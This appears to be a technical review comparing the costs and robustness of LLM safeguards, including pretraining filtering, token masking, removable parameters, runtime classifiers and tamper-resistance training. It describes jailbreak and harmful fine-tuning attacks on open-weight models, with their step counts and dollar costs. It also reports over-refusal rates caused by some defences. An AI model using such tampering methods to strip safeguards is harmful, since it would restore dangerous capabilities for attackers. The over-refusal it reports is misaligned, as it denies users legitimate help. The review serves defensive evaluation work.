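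How much this matters depends on what the attacker already understands. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could just read it, so the model may add little. But a model that can explain the paper would help a novice who found it and couldn't understand it.

The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and adding the results to the annealing data. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores on dangerous biology, possibly because even false papers taught it what plausible biology answers look like. A developer who did this would pay for a lot of generated text and might end up with a weaker safeguard.

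### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well at reducing toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues tried to improve a model's behaviour through its pretraining data, partly by filtering out toxic and harmful text. After safety fine-tuning, their filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones.

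O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of these models, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, then tried 250 new requests. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant on average. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Circuit breaking protected the same models fairly well.

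These results fit the earlier explanation that filtering works against precise facts found in relatively few documents. Insulting someone requires no such facts, since the words are ordinary and the training data still includes plenty of arguments in novels and news reports. Agreeing to a harmful request takes even less. The model can already follow instructions, so a few examples in the prompt may be enough.

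Maini and colleagues proposed that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That may be true of tendencies such as toxicity but not of subjects such as virology. Rathi and Radford suggest this may be because a model can refuse questions on a filtered subject just by detecting that the text is unlike its training data. Toxic text is harder to recognise because the training data contains the same words in harmless contexts.

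This is still a hypothesis, based partly on tests of two small models. If it is right, a developer would filter weapons-related knowledge out of the pretraining data and rely on refusal training or circuit breaking to control the model's behaviour.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article. If an article on growing vegetables indoors mentioned salmonella once, a medical filter would drop all the gardening advice along with that sentence. A token filter removes only the medical words.

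Rathi and Radford tested two ways to keep a model from learning medical knowledge during pretraining. In loss masking, the model can read the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, the training program also replaces each of them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The researchers chose medicine because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities.

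Token-filtered models retained more biology knowledge than document-filtered models that knew equally little about medicine. The largest token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little knowledge of biology and none of other subjects.

The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest models, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This measures the loss of medical knowledge, not how much more the developer has to pay. With removal, the model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

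Rathi and Radford say only that their token classifier takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining, but we can estimate the amount from its size. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and the paper gives its size as 224 million parameters. If each model is that size, labelling one token takes about 9 × 10⁸ FLOPs, at two FLOPs per parameter. Labelling all 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance* would take 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and training the two models would bring the total to about 1.7% of the pretraining computation. If 224 million is the combined size, the total would be about 0.8%.

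Token filtering probably takes one to two times as much computation as the two-stage document filter, because it has to label every token, whereas the document filter's blocklist clears most of the data before the classifier runs. For a model with only 1.8 billion parameters, labelling would add 4% to 8% to the computation needed for pretraining.

Token filtering may save money elsewhere because it removes less of the useful text. It also made refusal training work better. After the researchers trained their models to decline health questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

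Token removal was also much harder to attack. Undoing it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU and about nine times as many as undoing document filtering. The models in this study were all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the size of the advantage at that larger scale is uncertain.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Any filter depends on correct labels. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method proposed by Shilov and colleagues, is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. It sets aside a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject and deletes that part after training:

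1. When the model trains on text labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change.
2. When it trains on text that is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
3. On all other text, it trains normally.
4. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change the reserved weights most, because they already handle that subject. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, and the model would have learned Spanish from them.

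This protection makes training less efficient. Shilov and colleagues compared methods by how much computation an ordinary model would need to match the protected model's performance. A 5% penalty in the table below means the ordinary model would need 5% less computation than the protected one. They ran the tests on the Wikipedia model, with biology as the subject to remove.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
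|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Filter out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |

Higher figures are better in the biology column and worse in the others. The paper also gives SGTM's general penalty as 6% in places. The filters have negative penalties because the researchers kept the amount of training the same, so more of the filtered models' training was on general subjects.

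On these figures, SGTM is worth considering mainly when labels are poor. The simple biology filter removed nearly as much biology and did much less damage to knowledge of related subjects. SGTM also gave little extra protection against fine-tuning, which undid it after 92 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the simple filter.

SGTM could save money for a developer who wants two versions of a model, one with the dangerous knowledge for approved researchers and one without it for everyone else. Filtering would require two training runs, but SGTM needs only one, because deleting the reserved weights from the full model produces the restricted version. But with the settings in the table, the full model learned biology very badly, with a penalty of 85%. Looser settings reduced the penalty to 30% but left more biology knowledge in the model after deletion.

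### Distillation for a model that already exists

Filtering and SGTM have to be in place before pretraining starts. A developer who has already trained an unfiltered model can instead use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs.

Lee and colleagues showed why the imitator needs new weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something useful in its weights. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

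A developer can therefore suppress the dangerous knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learns the useful behaviour but little of the suppressed knowledge. The method described earlier, which adds noise to the old weights instead of replacing them completely, is a version that needs less computation. At its strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

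That comes on top of the original pretraining, so the total is equivalent to 1.6 to 1.8 training runs. In return, the method needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data. The result also depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works. In arithmetic tests that aimed to remove multiplication and division, RMU damaged the model's addition and subtraction, and the distilled model was less resistant than one made with a better unlearning method.

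The extra cost is much lower for a company that already planned to distil its model, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Developers often do this because the small model is cheaper to run. Running an unlearning method on the large model first would add little to the cost of distillation.

Researchers are also trying to move knowledge within a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them, and then deletes those experts. SGTM's masking rule did little by itself, leaving a WMDP score of 68.4%, because it keeps new knowledge out of the old weights but doesn't remove what they already contain. Even with the full method, deleting the new experts left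 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score, and removing those took a further cleanup step.

### Comparing the costs

| Method | Extra computation, as a share of one pretraining run | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage document filter | 0.83% | Count for a model with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Token filter | About 0.8% to 1.7% | Estimate for the same model |
| Removable parameters | 5% to 6% | Lost training efficiency in a model with 254 million parameters |
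| Distillation after unlearning | 60% to 80% | Experiments on small language and arithmetic models |

The percentages for filters measure the work the developer has to do. SGTM's percentage is a loss of general performance expressed as an equivalent amount of computation, and it excludes the larger loss in related subjects.

For a developer about to pretrain a model, a document filter is the cheapest option tested at a realistic scale. Token filtering may well be worth the extra computation if its advantages hold for larger models, especially when good text is scarce. Distillation makes more sense for a developer whose model is already finished, because filtering the data would mean paying for the whole pretraining run again.

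## When is one-off training cheaper than checking every request?

A safeguard in the weights uses less computation than checking every request once the model has processed enough tokens. For the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*, that happens after about 1.9 trillion tokens compared with a runtime check that adds 1% to inference computation, and after about 81 billion compared with one that adds 23.7%. Expert labour, lost capability and the risk of having to retrain can change these numbers substantially, or mean that the one-off work never becomes the cheaper option.

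### The break-even volume

Let F be the one-off cost in FLOPs, P the number of parameters, and r the cost of the runtime check as a share of inference. Inference takes about 2P FLOPs per token, so the check takes 2P × r. After T tokens, the checks have used 2P × r × T FLOPs. Setting this equal to F gives the break-even volume:

T = F ÷ (2P × r)

The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and their model has 6.86 billion parameters, so inference takes 1.37 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. Anthropic puts the overhead of its newest classifiers at about 1% and that of its first generation at 23.7%:

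- at 1%, T = 2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.37 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 trillion tokens;
- at 23.7%, T = 2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3.25 × 10⁹) ≈ 81 billion tokens.

These results are calculated rather than measured. They treat the 23.7%, which Anthropic estimated from API prices, as a share of FLOPs. They also assume that overheads measured on a large API model carry over to a small one, which is doubtful. On the 6.86-billion-parameter model, a probe backed by a 4-billion-parameter classifier would add about 3.2% at the escalation rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which lowers the break-even volume to about 600 billion tokens. Running the classifier on every token would lower it to 33 billion. A probe alone would add 0.1% and use less compute than the filter for the first 19 trillion tokens.

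In Anthropic's sample of real traffic, an exchange averaged about 20,000 tokens. At that length, 81 billion tokens is about 4 million exchanges, and 1.9 trillion is about 96 million. A hypothetical service handling a million such exchanges a day would pass 81 billion tokens in four days and 1.9 trillion in just over three months. One person running a downloaded copy nonstop at 50 tokens per second would need about 1,200 years to reach 1.9 trillion.

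For an open-weight model, the number of tokens that matters is the total across all copies. A hundred hosts that each process 19 billion tokens reach 1.9 trillion together. But the developer pays for the filter and the hosts save on the checks, so the developer may see none of the saving. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the same structure in an economic model of companies that build on a shared language model, where the provider's safety training benefits every company downstream. An API provider, by contrast, pays for both kinds of safeguard and keeps whatever it saves.

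### One per cent of what?

Developers often report a one-off cost as a share of the training run. If that share is s, and the run takes 6PD FLOPs on D training tokens, then:

T = (s × 6PD) ÷ (2P × r) = 3sD ÷ r

P cancels, so the break-even point T doesn't depend on the model's size. If s and r are both 1%, T is 3D, or 1.65 trillion tokens for a model trained on 550 billion. For this model, 1% of training compute is a fixed 2.26 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while 1% of inference compute starts at zero on the day of release and grows with use, with no upper limit.

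The formula counts training FLOPs as 6PD, so the filter's share has to be a share of 6PD too. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 0.83% is a share of the 8.32PD they measured. The same filter takes 1.16% of 6PD, which again gives 1.9 trillion tokens. Using 0.83% in the formula would give about 1.4 trillion, which is 28% too low.

Model size also cancels out only if the one-off cost grows with the model. TAR's cost does, because every gradient computation passes through all the weights. A filter's cost doesn't depend on model size, so a larger model reaches break-even sooner. The table applies the formula to the costs from the last two sections.

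| One-off safeguard | Break-even against a 1% check | Break-even against a 23.7% check |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filter, 6.86 billion parameters | 1.9 trillion tokens | 81 billion |
| Same filter, 70 billion parameters | 190 billion | 8 billion |
| TAR, 8 billion parameters | 300 billion | 13 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning, 550 billion training tokens | 99 to 132 trillion | 4.2 to 5.6 trillion |

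TAR looks better than the filter here because the table counts only computation and ignores the damage TAR does to the model.

### Turning FLOPs into money

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, estimates the price of computation from the $1.50 hourly rent of an Nvidia A100 processor, assuming that training uses 40% of the processor's rated speed. The result is about $3.36 per 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At this price, the filter's computation costs about $880, and a 1% check on the 6.86-billion-parameter model costs about 46 cents per billion tokens.

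The price per FLOP varies by job. The paper notes that generating text usually uses the processor less efficiently than training does, because the processor has to wait for data from memory. This raises the price of a check that writes out its reasoning. The increase should be smaller for a classifier that reads a finished text in one pass.

The *Deep Ignorance* filter also used its processors inefficiently, taking 2,880 processor-hours. In that time, a 1% check could cover about 42 trillion tokens at training speed, or 4.2 trillion at a tenth of that speed. Both figures are well above the 1.9 trillion from the FLOP count, so hours are the better measure for a developer who pays by the hour.

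### A fuller cost model

The simple formula assumes one model, a ready-made classifier, no harm to the model's usefulness and no mistakes. A fuller version is:

T = (A + nB + pQ − G) ÷ (2P × (r + u − c))

Here T is the total number of tokens over n versions of the model, and the other new symbols are:

- A, the cost of preparing the one-off safeguard, and B, the cost of applying it to one version;
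- G, the fixed cost of building the runtime classifier;
- c, the capability loss from the safeguard in the weights, and u, the losses that the runtime check causes, both as a share of inference cost;
- Q, the cost of repeating the one-off work, and p, the chance of having to do so.

#### Several versions

Preparing the *Deep Ignorance* filter took about 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and running it took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A developer who trains four versions, each on fresh data of the same size, prepares the filter once but runs it four times. At r = 1%, this lowers the break-even volume from 1.9 trillion tokens for a single version to about 900 billion per version. If all four versions use the same filtered data, the filter runs only once, and the break-even volume falls to about 480 billion tokens per version.

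TAR's cost can't be spread across models, because each new set of weights needs its own hardening run. For TAR to be cheaper than a check with 1% overhead, each version has to process 300 billion tokens before it is replaced. Replacing models frequently can therefore make checks cheaper than TAR, while it makes filtering more attractive.

#### Building the classifier

The runtime check's cost includes the fixed cost G. If G exceeds the one-off cost of the safeguard in the weights, that safeguard is cheaper from the first token.

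The computation in G can be small. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes probes to protect private data, trains simple linear classifiers on stored activations. It assumes that training Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier from Meta, took far more computation, though the figure is confidential. Training a classifier for longer doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to run it. *GuardReasoner* (2025) trains a safety classifier to reason before labeling, which made training 40% to 50% longer and raised the classifier's output from about 17 to 260 tokens per query and its running time from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

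Labour can easily cost more than computation. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for its first classifier prototype, more than 100 times the $880 for the filter's computation. O'Brien and colleagues got their expert-labelled papers free. A developer who could do the same would find filtering cheaper than a classifier with a bounty programme like Anthropic's, however little anyone used the model.

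But if the developer had to spend $200,000 on expert data, the amount spent on WMDP, and the API provider paid only for the bounties, filtering would cost about $106,000 more upfront. A 1% check would then remain cheaper for the first 230 trillion tokens. This is only a rough illustration, because the two projects covered different subjects and neither sum includes all staff costs. Still, it suggests that the cost of a few experts' time can matter more than the cost of compute in determining which option is cheaper.

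#### Losses on every use

Suppose a safeguard makes the model worse, and users need one 0.5% larger to get the same quality. They pay 0.5% more for every token, so c is 0.5%. If checking every request would add 1% to the cost of each token, this halves the saving from avoiding the check and doubles the filter's break-even volume to 3.8 trillion tokens.

If c is as large as r, and the check causes no losses of its own, the one-off cost is never recovered, however much the model is used. *RAS* (2026), which proposes a quick way to score the safety of many versions of a model, describes the same situation in its cost model. If the method saves no time per version, scoring more versions can't make up for the time spent setting it up.

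TAR is probably not cheaper than a check that adds 1% to the compute for each request. Its biology version lost 12.6 percentage points on harmless questions, and a model 1% larger would be very unlikely to recover them. The two-stage filter barely changed the model's general scores, so it would take almost no extra model size to make up the loss.

A developer can sometimes make up for the loss by training for longer. Shilov and colleagues tested a removable-parameter method that slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Offsetting that with extra training is a one-off cost of s = 6%. The break-even volume against a 1% check is then 18D, or 9.9 trillion tokens for a model trained on 550 billion.

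Safety training can harm a model even when it takes little compute. In *Safety Tax* (2025), refusal training for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 processors, but the paper's main finding is that such training makes these models worse at reasoning. *SAFEPATH* (2025) found that models trained to refuse directly took much less time on reasoning tests because they reasoned less, and their accuracy was low. The shorter reasoning would look like a saving in a comparison based only on FLOPs.

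Runtime checks also cause losses, so the formula includes u. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 runtime defences on six open-weight models. The most effective, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering it. With this defence, the models complied with 0% to 8.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 7.5% to 31.5% without any defence. But one defended model refused more than half the questions in a test of harmless questions containing alarming words, and Self-Defend also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks.

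Probes need the least computation, but they may also cause more false refusals. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless answers in a calibration set. On new harmless answers, four probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8%, while two text classifiers flagged 0.2% and 2.1%. For a provider that blocks whatever the monitor flags, a few extra refusals per hundred answers would probably outweigh the savings in computation.

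#### Doing the work again

If a developer filters out dangerous virology and learns after training that some branch of chemistry is just as dangerous, filtering again requires a new filter and a new pretraining run. Together these take about 3.17 × 10²² FLOPs, around 120 times the compute used for the first filter. Even a 1% chance of having to do this adds an average of 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the first filter used. It also raises the break-even volume against a check that adds 1% to inference compute from 1.9 trillion tokens to 4.2 trillion. If the repeat is certain, even a check that adds 23.7% uses less compute than filtering for nearly 10 trillion tokens.

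Few developers would discard a finished model for this reason. Most would wait for the next version, which they have to pretrain anyway, and pay only for new labels and another filtering run. Waiting leaves a gap in protection, which the developer could fill by suppressing the chemistry knowledge in the existing weights or adding a runtime check.

Changing a runtime check is usually much easier than retraining, because the main model stays as it is. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), which proposes a runtime safeguard, argues that safety training can be expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. The cost of updating a classifier includes new red-teaming, and Anthropic hasn't published a total for that.

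### What researchers have compared

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to use the same unit for the cost of a safeguard in the weights and the cost of a runtime check. In other areas, studies commonly calculate how many runs it takes for training to pay for itself. For example, *ML-Agent* (2025) divides a training cost of $323 by the saving per run and finds that a small model trained to do machine-learning tasks usually recovers that cost after a few thousand runs.

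*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) describes the trade-off qualitatively. Fine-tuning adds no time or computation at inference, but it may take a lot of both beforehand, especially for very large models. The paper measures the delay from its own runtime safeguard but treats the computation needed for training as out of scope. Guan and colleagues test both safety training and monitors, but they report computing requirements only for the monitors.

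*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) contains nearly all the numbers needed to compare one-off training with checking every request. It covers jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The two safety-training methods it lists took 5.5 and 4.2 hours, while the four runtime defences added between 0.05 and 7.5 seconds to a query containing 64 such examples.

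Dividing the training time by the time a runtime defence adds to each query gives the break-even number of queries. The 5.5 hours of training equal 19,800 seconds, so training takes less total time than the slowest runtime defence after 2,640 queries. For the fastest defence, which just appends one safe example to the prompt, the break-even point is 396,000 queries. This assumes that training and inference ran on the same hardware. If training used eight processors and inference used one, both break-even numbers would be eight times as large. Neither training method is meant to resist tampering, so the result applies only to a model that stays on the provider's servers.

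### Why the cheaper safeguard may be the wrong one

A break-even volume can't settle the choice alone, because it compares only price and the two safeguards differ in what they cover. The *Deep Ignorance* filter covers one part of biology. Anthropic's 1% system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a provider could extend it to fraud or self-harm. A filter for each of those subjects would need its own expert labels, and filtering has worked poorly against tendencies such as toxicity.

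The safeguards also fail in different ways. A jailbreak that gets past a runtime check gives the attacker access to everything the model learned in training. A model trained on filtered data has learned much less that an attacker could use, but it can still use a dangerous paper that someone pastes into the prompt. A classifier that reads the whole exchange might catch that.

Filtering may even make classification easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that an advanced model without the dangerous knowledge would have to reason at length to work out an answer, which would give a classifier more text to examine. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They also suggest a provider could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. According to their results, the developer could train the missing subject back in fairly efficiently, so the second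 model wouldn't need a separate pretraining run.

Runtime checks can also restore much of the safety that a model loses through fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The average success rate of AIM, a well-known jailbreak, rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. On one of these models, with 14 billion parameters, they then used a probe to block harmful answers, which cut the average jailbreak success rate after fine-tuning from 50.0% to 4.2% and slightly increased false refusals. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore has a good reason to keep paying for runtime checks after safety training.

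An API provider may reasonably use both a filter and per-request checks. If it already runs checks, adding a filter can be worthwhile without replacing them, as long as the remaining risk justifies about $880 of computation plus the cost of expert labels. It probably does for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The formula doesn't apply to a copy of the model on a private computer, because the developer can't ensure that every request there is checked. A developer planning an open release should therefore compare the cost of building a safeguard into the weights with the risk of releasing the model without one, or with the cost of keeping the weights private.

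## How much must an attacker spend to undo the safeguards?

An attacker can usually undo refusal training or tamper-resistance training for a few dollars of computation, plus the cost of any failed attempts. Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out of the pretraining data costs more, mostly because the attacker needs expert text. Training a new model costs far more than the computation for either attack, and that cost is the upper limit on how expensive a safeguard in the weights can usefully make an attack.

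### The price of a long attack

Before attacking their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues compared the sizes of the attacks in ten earlier studies that had used fine-tuning to draw out dangerous biology. Five stopped before 400 steps, and eight used fewer than 1,300 different examples. Their own attack was larger than any of these, at 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. They ran four such attacks on each model and don't specify whether the 17 hours cover one run or all four, so a single run may have taken as little as 8.5 processor-hours.

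By the 6PD rule, one run that updates all the weights takes:

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

The table compares this with what the developer spent. The prices use the $3.36 per 10¹⁸ FLOPs from *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

| Job | FLOPs | Price | Multiple of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | $42 | 1 |
| Building and running the filter | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | $880 | 21 |
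| Pretraining the model | 3.14 × 10²² | $105,000 | 2,500 |

So the attack took about a twentieth as much computation as the filter and 0.04% as much as the training run. Renting processors by the hour might cost more than $42 because real programs waste processor time, but even at $10 an hour, a deliberately high guess, 34 hours would cost $340.

The filtered models largely withstood this attack, so $42 is the cost of an attempt that mostly failed. Even so, such a small sum is a weak deterrent. O'Brien and colleagues write that 300 million tokens isn't a very large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and skill to run thousands more. They also say their attacks can only put a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since someone else may find a better attack.

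TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, does worse in the same comparison. Training the biology version takes about 60,750 gradient computations, and the researchers' standard test attack takes 500, so the developer does roughly 120 times as much work as the attacker. With batches of the size used in TAR's training, the training costs about $160 and the attack about $1.30. Some of these attacks worked, unlike the attack on the filtered models.

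But the ratio matters less than the attacker's total cost. A developer might think it worthwhile to spend $1 million to make an attack cost $100,000, because the protection covers every copy of the model. But only the first attacker has to spend that money. Once someone has removed a safeguard and uploaded the tampered model, others can download it for free.

### What a patient attacker can achieve

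Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to measure what an attacker can achieve by trying many versions of an attack. They test 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. They use nine kinds of tampering: two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six use harmful data, and one changes the model's activations but not its weights. They run 40 trials of each kind, or 360 per model. If every trial cost as much as the 500-step attack on TAR, 40 trials of one kind would cost about $50 and all 360 about $470.

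The researchers measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a language model scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. An attempt counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, full fine-tuning made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. An attacker who checked only whether the model complied might not notice the damage.

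All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had an average score between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker doesn't need to know which kind is best.

Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test with 30 trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hossain and colleagues call these results preliminary because they tried only two models above 8 billion parameters and did not run every attack on them.

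#### How the defended models did

Of the five defended versions, TAR did best, lowering worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. About 0.08 of that gap came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The attacker was allowed to lose up to a tenth of the TAR model's score, so the tampered TAR model was also much less capable than a tampered undefended one. This lower capability may offer some protection, but it also makes the model less useful to honest users.

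CRL, a later form of circuit breaking, reduced the accidental harm caused by fine-tuning on harmless data. After such fine-tuning, the model trained with CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both models scored 0.85.

Those five models came ready-made from the defences' developers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL and two others left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and a method called CTRL badly damaged both Llama models, lowering their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the models' average harmfulness after attack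 was still at least 0.70.

Some of these defences were originally tested against much weaker attackers. To see whether that explained the failures, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and searched for the best settings for two of the defences. Booster then cut the harmfulness of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. When the researchers restored the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached 0.82 or higher in every combination.

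So Booster does work against 64 steps of training on mostly harmless text. That is a reasonable model of a careless customer, or of someone slipping a few bad examples past an API provider, but not of a person who has the weights and can train them for a weekend.

TamperBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. It doesn't cover models that never learned the dangerous material, so these results don't apply to pretraining data filtering.

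### Why claimed resistance shrinks under outside testing

Outside testers have found much less resistance than defence papers often claim, and Hossain and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the lack of a shared test. Researchers choose their own attacks, harmfulness scores and measures of usefulness, and the papers on TAR, Vaccine, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training share no standard evaluation. A team that chooses the attacks on its own defence can easily miss one that would be obvious to someone else.

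The dispute over TAR began in 2024, when Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The group included Peter Henderson, who had proposed the earlier self-destructing models on which TAR builds. They repeated the attacks with different random seeds and made ordinary changes to the training program, the prompt format or the data. Changes of this kind overturned conclusions from the original tests, according to *A Few Steps Further*, a study by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) of why such defences fail. O'Brien and colleagues add that Qi's group found TAR models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Some of the group's attacks, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, continued well after they had succeeded.

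Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claim in their revised paper, where they cite this work and thank five of the critics for useful discussions. They argue that a developer can patch TAR's weaknesses. They did so for one type of attack and expect that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses.

That patch worked, and a defence is better if it survives more kinds of attack. But patching would be enough only if the list of effective attacks were short and the developer could find all of them before release. Several of the 26 test attacks on TAR's biology version still worked, which suggests that the list is not that short.

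### Why resistance wears off

Qi and colleagues changed the details of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues kept the details fixed and let the attacker continue for longer. They also looked at how fifteen recent defences represent a future attacker, and sorted them into four types:

| What the developer trains against | Examples | What limits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine | The size of the changes |
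| Useful information in the model's activations on harmful text | RepNoise | The activations as they were before release |
| A simulated attack | TAR, Booster | The length and type of the simulation |
| Harmful progress without damage to general ability | Self-degraded defence | The learned link between the two |

The limit is easiest to see in the defences against small changes. Let θ be the model's weights and L its loss on safe behaviour. The developer looks for weights that minimise:

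the largest value of L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in a set Δ

If training succeeds, the model stays safe after any weight change in the set Δ. An attacker who trains for t steps changes the weights by δ(t), which is small at first and probably lies inside Δ. As t grows, δ(t) can move outside Δ, where the developer hasn't trained the model to stay safe. TAR uses simulated attacks of 64 steps in place of Δ. Its protection can extend beyond 64 steps, as it did in the original tests, but TAR doesn't train the model against longer attacks.

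To test this account, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 public examples of harmful requests and answers for three passes (3,375 steps). Assuming an average of 200 tokens per example, this attack costs less than a dollar. The researchers repeated it at three learning rates and took measurements at 21 points in each run.

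All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than they were at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average rise of 0.372. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

Some attacks left the model's general ability intact, while others damaged it. An attack on Llama 2 protected by Vaccine raised its harmfulness score from 0.013 to 0.393 and its average score on four general tests from 0.451 to 0.537. On Qwen3-8B protected by VAA, a defence that emphasises the safety examples the model handles worst, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the model would be of little use to an attacker.

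VAA also produced the one clear exception, on the open chat model Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 in every run. But the protected model performed poorly even before the attack, scoring 0.425 on the general tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. The researchers don't know whether the protection would hold up under a longer attack.

These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Zloczower and colleagues didn't measure when each model left the region its developer had protected. They report that in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. For those models, the defence may have barely delayed the attack, so there was little resistance that could wear off. Each attack used one random seed and one dataset, and the study didn't test any defences that remove information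 from activations.

The practical advice from Zloczower and colleagues is still sound. A developer should keep extending the attack, plot how harmful and how capable the model is as it continues, and compare the results with those of an undefended model. They take the idea from older research on adversarial attacks, which recommends checking that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. That research also found few realistic cases where an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

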